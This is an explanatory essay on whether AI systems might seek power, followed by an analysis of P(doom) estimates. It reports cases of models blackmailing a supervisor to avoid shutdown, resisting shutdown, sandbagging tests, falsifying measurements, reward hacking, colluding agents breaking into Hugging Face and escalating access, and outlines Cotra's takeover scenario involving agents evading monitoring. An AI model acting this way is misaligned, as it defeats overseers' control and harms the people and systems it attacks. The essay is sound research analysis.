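An AI system able to take over would be no danger if it never tried. Since 2025, researchers have had much more behaviour to study in judging whether one might try. Models have blackmailed a fictional supervisor and kept working after a warning that they were about to shut down. During one test, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's real computers. It is harder to say why they did these things.

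Suppose an AI agent copies a file of passwords that it has no permission to open. It might be persisting at a difficult task, and would have left the file alone if the task had been easier. It might be confused, perhaps mistaking the whole company for a simulation. It might be imitating stories in its training data in which AIs steal passwords. Or it might be pursuing power, and want passwords that could be useful later. These explanations can overlap. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents seek power as a means to something else, so persistence at a task could turn into the pursuit of power.

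### Models that faced replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 leading models from several developers. The researchers placed each model in a fictional company, gave it a harmless business goal, and let it read sensitive information and send emails without approval. In some versions the company planned to replace the model with an updated one, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer resorted to malicious behaviour in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

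In the best-known case, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Claude 4 could work out from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and meant to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The models did not cause harm at random. A chart in Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) shows no problem when the model faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. But the researchers had deliberately left the models no harmless alternative, so the results do not show how often a model would cause harm in an ordinary office.

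Anthropic's researchers later attributed the blackmail to imitation, saying that its source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). On this view, the test looked like the beginning of a familiar story, and Claude continued it in the usual way.

This may explain where the behaviour came from, but the behaviour is still blackmail. It matters more whether a model behaves like this only in situations that resemble the stories. Anthropic has experimented with training models on new documents, including fictional stories and discussions of who Claude is, and has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In a follow-up, however, Anthropic describes other failures that are much less like the plot of a film, including agents that altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript.

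A model can do badly on such a test without being very dangerous. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that the company's models from summer 2025 posed no significant risk of acting autonomously in ways that would contribute to a catastrophe.

### Models that kept working

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most thorough test of whether models resist shutdown. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to keep answering problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

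At first, the models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

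Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained the request more clearly. Three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the researchers told them how to shut themselves down. They also stopped resisting when they learned that the reason was to replace them with a more capable system, and that they would be wiped. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more on hearing this, and a model hiding that wish would have had little reason to resist so openly at first. Persistence at the task, with some confusion about the instructions, explains these results better than a wish to survive.

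### Whether reinforcement learning makes it worse

Reinforcement learning rewards a model directly for succeeding at a task, so it is a natural place to look for evidence that training makes models pursue convergent instrumental goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 publicly released copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. Each copy answered the same 76 prompts, which concerned behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deceiving people. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed the behaviour in question.

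| Point in training | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from worked examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first, but by the end of training it was less than half what it had been after the worked examples. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent over the same period, though Alparslan and colleagues did not test the stages in between.

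This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always strengthens convergent behaviour. However, the training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, and acquiring resources or deceiving people does not help much with those. Rewarding a model for running a profitable business would be a harder test.

The measurements are also rough. With only 76 prompts, each answer changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 69 per cent of answers on average, and on only 55 per cent at the peak. Some prompts almost invite bad behaviour. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and must describe its plans, including any steps people may not immediately notice. An underhand reply may just be an answer to the question.

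Other training has had the opposite effect. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 study in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise reports that training reinforced elaborate cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether it rewards cheating.

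### Models that reason about their tests

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has found behaviour closer to what the convergence thesis predicts. According to *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed on a test to keep abilities it could use for a long-term goal. It also submitted false measurements to auditors, though it was deceptive less often than o3. Wording such as "Your only goal is" strongly influenced this behaviour, so some of the single-mindedness came from the testers' instructions.

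Test results become harder to interpret when models reason about the tests. OpenAI describes how a model might recognise that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it will score well by following every instruction, however dangerous. The model would then fail because it was trying to pass, whereas Bostrom worried that an unfriendly AI would pass its tests. In some scenarios the reasoning became so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test.

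### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident had its origins in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages during training, although they were supposed to work alone. OpenAI says one of its teams saw some of this in late May, but that the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how much it mattered. The hacking test then resumed, and from 10 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

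Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

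| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail.

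Most of this looks like persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, who denies that the system had gone rogue. He says it was asked to do something and cheated to do it.

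The agents acted this way partly because they wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, and OpenAI says that none of their further efforts improved their scores.

Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access to private data. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

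The 66 agents that were interested in infrastructure or credentials are better evidence of power-seeking. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and information that might be useful to the group. This is what instrumental convergence would look like on a small scale. But some agents knowingly risked ending their own runs to get information for the rest, so they were hardly protecting their own survival. The agents also worked hard to fool the scorer but seldom seemed interested in deceiving people, although the investigators say they may have missed more serious cases.

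OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns of behaviour: cheating to get rewards, persisting at apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It had run the test without many of the protections in its customers' systems. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT setup could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI nevertheless called the incident a "warning shot" and put its largest planned training run on hold.

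Others think this understates the problem. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI for seeing the trouble as mostly mundane. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack the first known case of a company's AIs escaping its control and doing something that would be a serious felony if a human did it.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws the strongest conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She imagines a group of agents that secretly keeps itself running inside an AI company, compromises the monitoring and recruits newer models. In her scenario, the company gives the agents more and more of its work, and governments and armies come to depend on systems the agents control. A reader of her essay suggests a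 simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful.

Her 50 per cent figure is an impression rather than a measurement. The attack does show that large numbers of agents can cooperate for days on something they recognise as forbidden. But her scenario also requires agents that want to stay hidden from people for months, and she acknowledges that the agents in the attack were not trying very hard to be sneaky.

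### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic checked its own tests after the attack and found that its models had also reached real systems. It said in July that the incidents began in April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

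The obvious explanation is that Claude was confused, since the people running the test had given it false information. The models had received safety training, but they ran without the automatic filters and monitoring that Anthropic usually adds to prevent misuse. A model's attack on a website it believes is simulated is little evidence of whether it would attack one it knew was real. But it does show that a capable model can damage real systems because it wrongly believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began checking its records.

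### Thorstad on shutdown

People who doubt the takeover argument often say that we could switch off a dangerous AI. The usual reply is that it is hard to design a competent agent that would let us do so, even when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty and reconstructs the experimental argument for it as follows.

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
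2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some of them will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad does not expect opponents to dispute the first two steps, but he thinks the third needs much more evidence. Nothing terrible would have happened if the models in Schlatter's experiment had gone on solving maths problems. The experiment was a single study of one task, and most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the models it tested.

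Thorstad also examines two theorems. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the outcome it expects if nobody does. Thorstad replies that his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. An urgent request is also evidence that something is going badly wrong, which gives an agent that cares about the outcome another reason to comply.

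Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of values that fits its training. In a new situation, most such values may not favour shutdown. Thorstad objects that models learn general lessons, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

If people exaggerate the risk that AI systems will resist shutdown, they may sacrifice too much usefulness to prevent it. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference about how long they run. The agents played a game in which they collected coins and could press a button to play for longer. Thorstad points out that these agents would choose a short game about as often as a long one, even if the long game offered far more coins. An agent that has no preference about whether it gets enough time to finish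 its work will often be less useful.

Defenders of the takeover argument can reply that their theory predicts early and weak forms of power-seeking. A system that cannot take over has little reason to try, so before any catastrophe we should expect smaller acts, such as stealing passwords and tampering with tests. Researchers also cannot let a model cause a real catastrophe to find out whether it would accept shutdown, though they could simulate one.

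The Hugging Face attack, which happened after Thorstad wrote his paper, strengthens this reply. He suggests that agents which care about human preferences will respect them, but in the attack hundreds of agents knew they were doing something unwanted and carried on. The attack did not test whether they would have stopped if someone had explained the danger and asked them to, so it does not refute his point about requests.

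However, persistence, confusion and imitation would also produce stolen passwords and tampering, so these behaviours do not favour the theory over its rivals. Its defenders also need to say in advance what evidence would count against it, because nothing could if they treated good behaviour as a sign that an AI was waiting for a chance to act.

### Telling the explanations apart

The table lists observations that would help.

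| Explanation | Observations in its favour | Observations against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence at a task | Misbehaviour falls when the task is possible, or when the model gets credit for saying that it is not | The model carries on after finishing the task |
| Confusion | Misbehaviour stops when someone explains the situation and the rules | The model writes that an action is forbidden and does it anyway |
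| Imitation of training text | Misbehaviour disappears when the situation stops resembling a story, or when developers remove such stories from the training data | It is just as common in situations unlike anything in the training data |
| Pursuit of power | Models with many different goals acquire access they do not need for the present task, keep it afterwards and hide it from people | Models give up access and accept shutdown even when they could avoid it unnoticed |

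Some of these tests are already possible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to remove parts of the training data and see how a model's behaviour changes. If removing stories about evil AIs had no effect on blackmail, that would count strongly against the imitation theory. OpenAI is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken. If persistence is the main cause, this training should greatly reduce attacks like the one on Hugging Face, even in situations the training did not cover.

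The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still trying to get their answers past the scorer. It would be much more worrying if a model secretly kept access to other computers after it had finished its task and had nothing more to gain from its score.

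## How probable the catastrophe is

The behaviour of current systems fits very different views of how likely a catastrophe is. People who work on AI often state their view as P(doom), their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Many name a figure that seems right to them. Some philosophers have tried to do better by dividing the question into parts that are easier to judge. They list either what would have to go wrong or what could save us, estimate each item and multiply.

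### Carlsmith's six numbers

In 2021, Carlsmith gave a probability to each of his six premises about what would have to go wrong, assuming each time that the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 | Probability that this and all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
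| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He arrived at a probability of about 5 per cent that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new numbers for the separate premises.

He had the most doubts about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. He thought it would be very hard to build a capable system that would not seek power in any circumstances, but perhaps much easier to build one that would behave well in the situations it actually met. He also thought fifty years was a long time for researchers to make progress. As for disempowerment, a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of humans losing control.

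Anyone who repeats the calculation today might count the possibility and incentives premises as already true, since companies are competing to build agents that can plan long projects and outdo the best humans at some kinds of research. The overall probability would then be just under 10 per cent if the other four numbers stayed the same. It would be odd not to revise those too, because if such systems have arrived decades early, researchers have had much less time to learn how to align them, and incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are relevant to the later premises.

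Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the overall probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He worries that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already concerned about it, and that predictions this specific usually turn out wrong. But power-seeking AI could also cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

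### Four chances of survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of safety and argue that humanity survives if any one of them works.

AI would reach a technical plateau if the science proved too hard. The three philosophers object that companies are putting enormous amounts of money and talent into AI, that extra computing power has improved models predictably, and that AI may help to design better AI. Some critics say that language models will never learn to plan just by getting bigger. The philosophers answer that this may affect the next few decades, but that their estimate covers thousands of years.

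In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Governments and companies would first have to agree that the danger is real, then give up large profits and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them, but small accidents may not be frightening enough, and very large ones are less likely. Cars remain legal although they kill more than a million people a year. The Hindenburg disaster did end the development of airships, but no such reaction to an accident has yet held back a technology for a thousand years.

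If neither plateau occurs, the AIs might still have benign goals, even if they don't care about us. They might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave to explore space. Cappelen and colleagues object that companies will train AI workers to help one business beat another, so the AIs' goals will conflict with some people's from the start. They add that AI systems and humans will compete for resources and control, and that a company whose AI left for space would build a more useful one. Cappelen and colleagues also have little faith in the usual training method, in which people choose the better of two answers and developers adjust the model towards those choices.

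The remaining hope is oversight, in which people detect and disable every AI that plans to destroy them. But human supervisors make mistakes, off switches can fail, and a new ability may appear before anyone has learned to control it. Even if developers achieved perfect safety for a while, they would be tempted to give up some of it to make their systems more powerful.

To calculate P(doom), they multiply together each layer's chance of failing, assuming the earlier layers have failed. The table shows the chance of success that each of their imaginary estimators gives each layer, in the order above.

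| Estimator | Chance that each layer works | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65.6% |

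The pessimist gives each layer nine times the chance of failure that the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think their objections make the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable, and they put P(doom) at 5 per cent or more. To get below 5 per cent, even someone who sees an 80 per cent chance that one of the two plateaus will save us must be more than 75 per cent sure that benign goals or oversight would save us otherwise.

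### Does conflict lead to destruction?

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc replies that the three philosophers' case against benign goals fails. They argue that AI systems will come into conflict with people, but he says conflict need not end in destruction. Nation-states make long-term plans, favour some people over others and get into serious conflicts, yet it does not follow that a very powerful state would want to destroy humanity. Anyone who predicted this would have to explain how it might happen, perhaps by discussing nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Svarc thinks the three philosophers need to give a similar explanation for AI.

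He finds their other objections no stronger. Like Thorstad, he points out that AI systems could find power useful without seeking enough of it to destroy humanity. The three philosophers support their doubts about training with a list of almost 100 failures, but half of these are older than the method they criticise. In one example from a study they cite, a model asks an unnecessary question before doing a sum. He adds that any reasons companies have not to build AI that ignores us are much weaker than their reasons not to build AI that wants us dead.

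The comparison with states is less reassuring than it seems, because states consist of people and need them, whereas a very powerful AI might not. Svarc also offers no evidence that AI systems will have benign goals, and argues only that nobody has shown this to be unlikely. His argument can still make a large difference to the total. If the moderate optimist became 90 per cent confident in benign goals, P(doom) would fall from 6.25 to 1.25 per cent.

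### What can go wrong with the sums

An estimator may also overlook a way humanity could survive. Dung imagines many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned and beyond human control. If one tried to take over, the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight, but Dung points out that classifying it that way doesn't help if nobody considered it when assigning a probability to oversight.

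Dung concludes that a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on P(doom), because adding any forgotten way would lower the estimate. An argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because it leaves out other kinds of catastrophe. Dung recommends using both, and suspecting a mistake if the lower bound is higher than the upper one. This is sensible, but the bounds depend on the accuracy of the estimates used to calculate them. Both calculations must also concern the same event. Carlsmith's covers power-seeking AI before 2070, while the three philosophers include misuse by terrorists and look thousands of years ahead.

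Dependence between the steps can also distort the total. Someone who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right might average their numbers, give each layer a 50 per cent chance of holding and arrive at a 6.25 per cent chance of catastrophe. The correct answer is the average of their two totals, about 33 per cent. Failure of the first layer would be strong evidence that the pessimist was right, which would reduce the second layer's chance of holding to 18 per cent. Both methods tell people to assume that the earlier steps have gone badly, but Carlsmith warns that this is hard to imagine properly.

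The number of premises can also affect the estimate. Someone who is reluctant to be more than 90 per cent sure of anything will give an argument with ten premises a probability of at most 35 per cent, and one with twenty premises at most 12 per cent, however good the evidence. If they are equally reluctant to rule out survival stories, their P(doom) will fall each time somebody adds another story. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent. The result was again about 5 per cent, though he admits that he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises. Using fewer premises can also mislead, since it is easy to overlook that one broad premise may require several things to happen.

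Finally, small risks add up over long periods, and Cappelen and colleagues rely on this in their case against oversight. If oversight had a one in 1,000 chance of failing fatally each year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000. But this assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it halved every century, the total risk would stay below 19 per cent for ever. Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to keep bringing new periods of danger, even if AI also helps to improve safety. Nobody has much evidence about which pattern the risk would follow over thousands of years.

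### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

One can also estimate the probability by surveying experts instead of building a model. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the method. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

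*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, they gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the next survey, the median answer to the same question was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent.

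The researchers' estimates vary widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers in the newer survey answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter answered 25 per cent or more. He thinks that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that there is no consensus on this question.

The wording of the extinction question seems to have had a limited effect on the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions asked in 2023 produced a median of 5 per cent, and the fourth produced 10. Wording had a larger effect on questions about timing. In the newer survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. It is hard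 to see how machines could do every task more cheaply than people 56 years before they could do every job, so many respondents had probably not thought the matter through.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to the kind of people who choose to attend. The AI Impacts survey probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to, and all its answers predate the events of 2025 and 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey about policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping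 the development of the most advanced AI.

Recent forecasts of disaster often concern much smaller events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that included experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
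| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by the end of 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters | May–June 2026 | The same | 70% |

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe depend heavily on how the word is defined. An accident that killed 50 people would be terrible, but it would be nowhere near human extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, under a definition that included any loss of more than $100 billion. By contrast, an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced an estimate of about 3 per cent for human extinction from AI this century.

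### The warnings of September 2026

Two statements brought P(doom) to a much wider public. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes him accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the fear was sincere and said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years.

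Coxon gave no probability. Someone who says that AI "could" kill us all by 2030 might think the chance is 1 per cent or 50. Hubinger's figure is more definite and more alarming than the survey medians, because it covers only extinction and only one decade. Neither man published a calculation with his statement, so outsiders cannot see which step they would dispute. (Some critics also suspect a commercial motive, but a motive does not make an estimate wrong.)

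Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10 per cent sounds scientific and suggests special knowledge, though no data support it. Her own article turns his estimate into a chance of destruction by 2030, which shows how easily such figures change as people repeat them. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, the computing professor Hussein Abbass calls these percentages "absolutely unscientific". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, accepts part of the criticism. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he says that 10 per cent within a decade does not seem unreasonable, but that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

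### What a probability means without a precedent

An insurer can estimate how likely a house is to burn down from records of similar houses, but no comparable records exist for the development of superintelligence. If a probability has to be a measured frequency, then P(doom) is undefined and Abbass is right.

People can use probabilities to say how strongly they expect something. If you think a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance, you expect it about as strongly as you would expect to draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. Such a number can be unreasonable even though nobody has measured anything. For example, it is inconsistent to give extinction from AI by 2050 a probability of 20 per cent and any AI disaster that kills at least 50 people by then a probability of 10 per cent, because extinction would be such a disaster. Forecasters can also build up a record on smaller events, but skill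 at predicting elections or accidents might not carry over to something as unusual as extinction, which would leave nobody to check the forecasts.

Two people can give the same probability with very different amounts of evidence behind it. An estimate based on a lot of evidence usually changes little when more arrives. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled in about a year, so a range such as 1 to 40 per cent may describe his position better than any single figure.

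He still prefers rough numbers to phrases such as "significant risk", because they make it easier to find out where people disagree. He also observes that our actions are often bets about the future, even if we never state a forecast. A government that leaves AI companies alone is acting as if the danger were small enough to accept, even if it refuses to estimate the danger on the grounds that an estimate would be unscientific.

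### How much action a small probability would justify

With more than eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average, without counting anyone born later. This holds whether the risk falls from 50 per cent to 49 or from 2 to 1. The case for an action depends on how far it would lower the risk, so a large risk that nobody can reduce may justify less spending than a small one that people could easily halve.

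If a superintelligence would end all death, delaying it by a year would allow about 62 million deaths, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. The delay would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by almost 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. If the superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough. Cappelen and colleagues add that advanced AI might make humanity less likely to die out from other causes, which would also count against delay.

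Many decisions don't require an exact figure. According to IDM, many systems for managing risk would class a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and normally require action to reduce it. One reader of Hanania's article argues that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for much the same policies, since both are far too high. Another points out that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to step in. It would be a mistake to cite their low estimates as a reason for governments to do nothing.

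Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people choosing a safety strategy should ask how probable doom would be if they adopted it. That probability may depend on who else adopts the strategy. Anthropic used to promise that it would halt development if it could not control the risks. Prothom Alo reports that the company dropped the pledge this year, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone. An agreement that also bound those rivals might lower the risk much more than a pause by one company.

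People who agree on P(doom) may also disagree about what to do. Those who rely on AI systems having benign goals have reason to treat the systems well, and perhaps give them rights, so that they have less cause for conflict with us. Those who rely on oversight should fund better ways to detect and disable dangerous AI. For those who rely on a ban, preventing a smaller disaster could be harmful, because the disaster might have led to the ban. The three philosophers illustrate this with a story in which a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city is unharmed, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity.

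They suggest that safety researchers should also prepare to turn accidents and near-accidents into support for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let disasters happen. A warning may be effective even if there are few victims. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, yet within two months of OpenAI admitting that its agents were responsible, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about slowing down.
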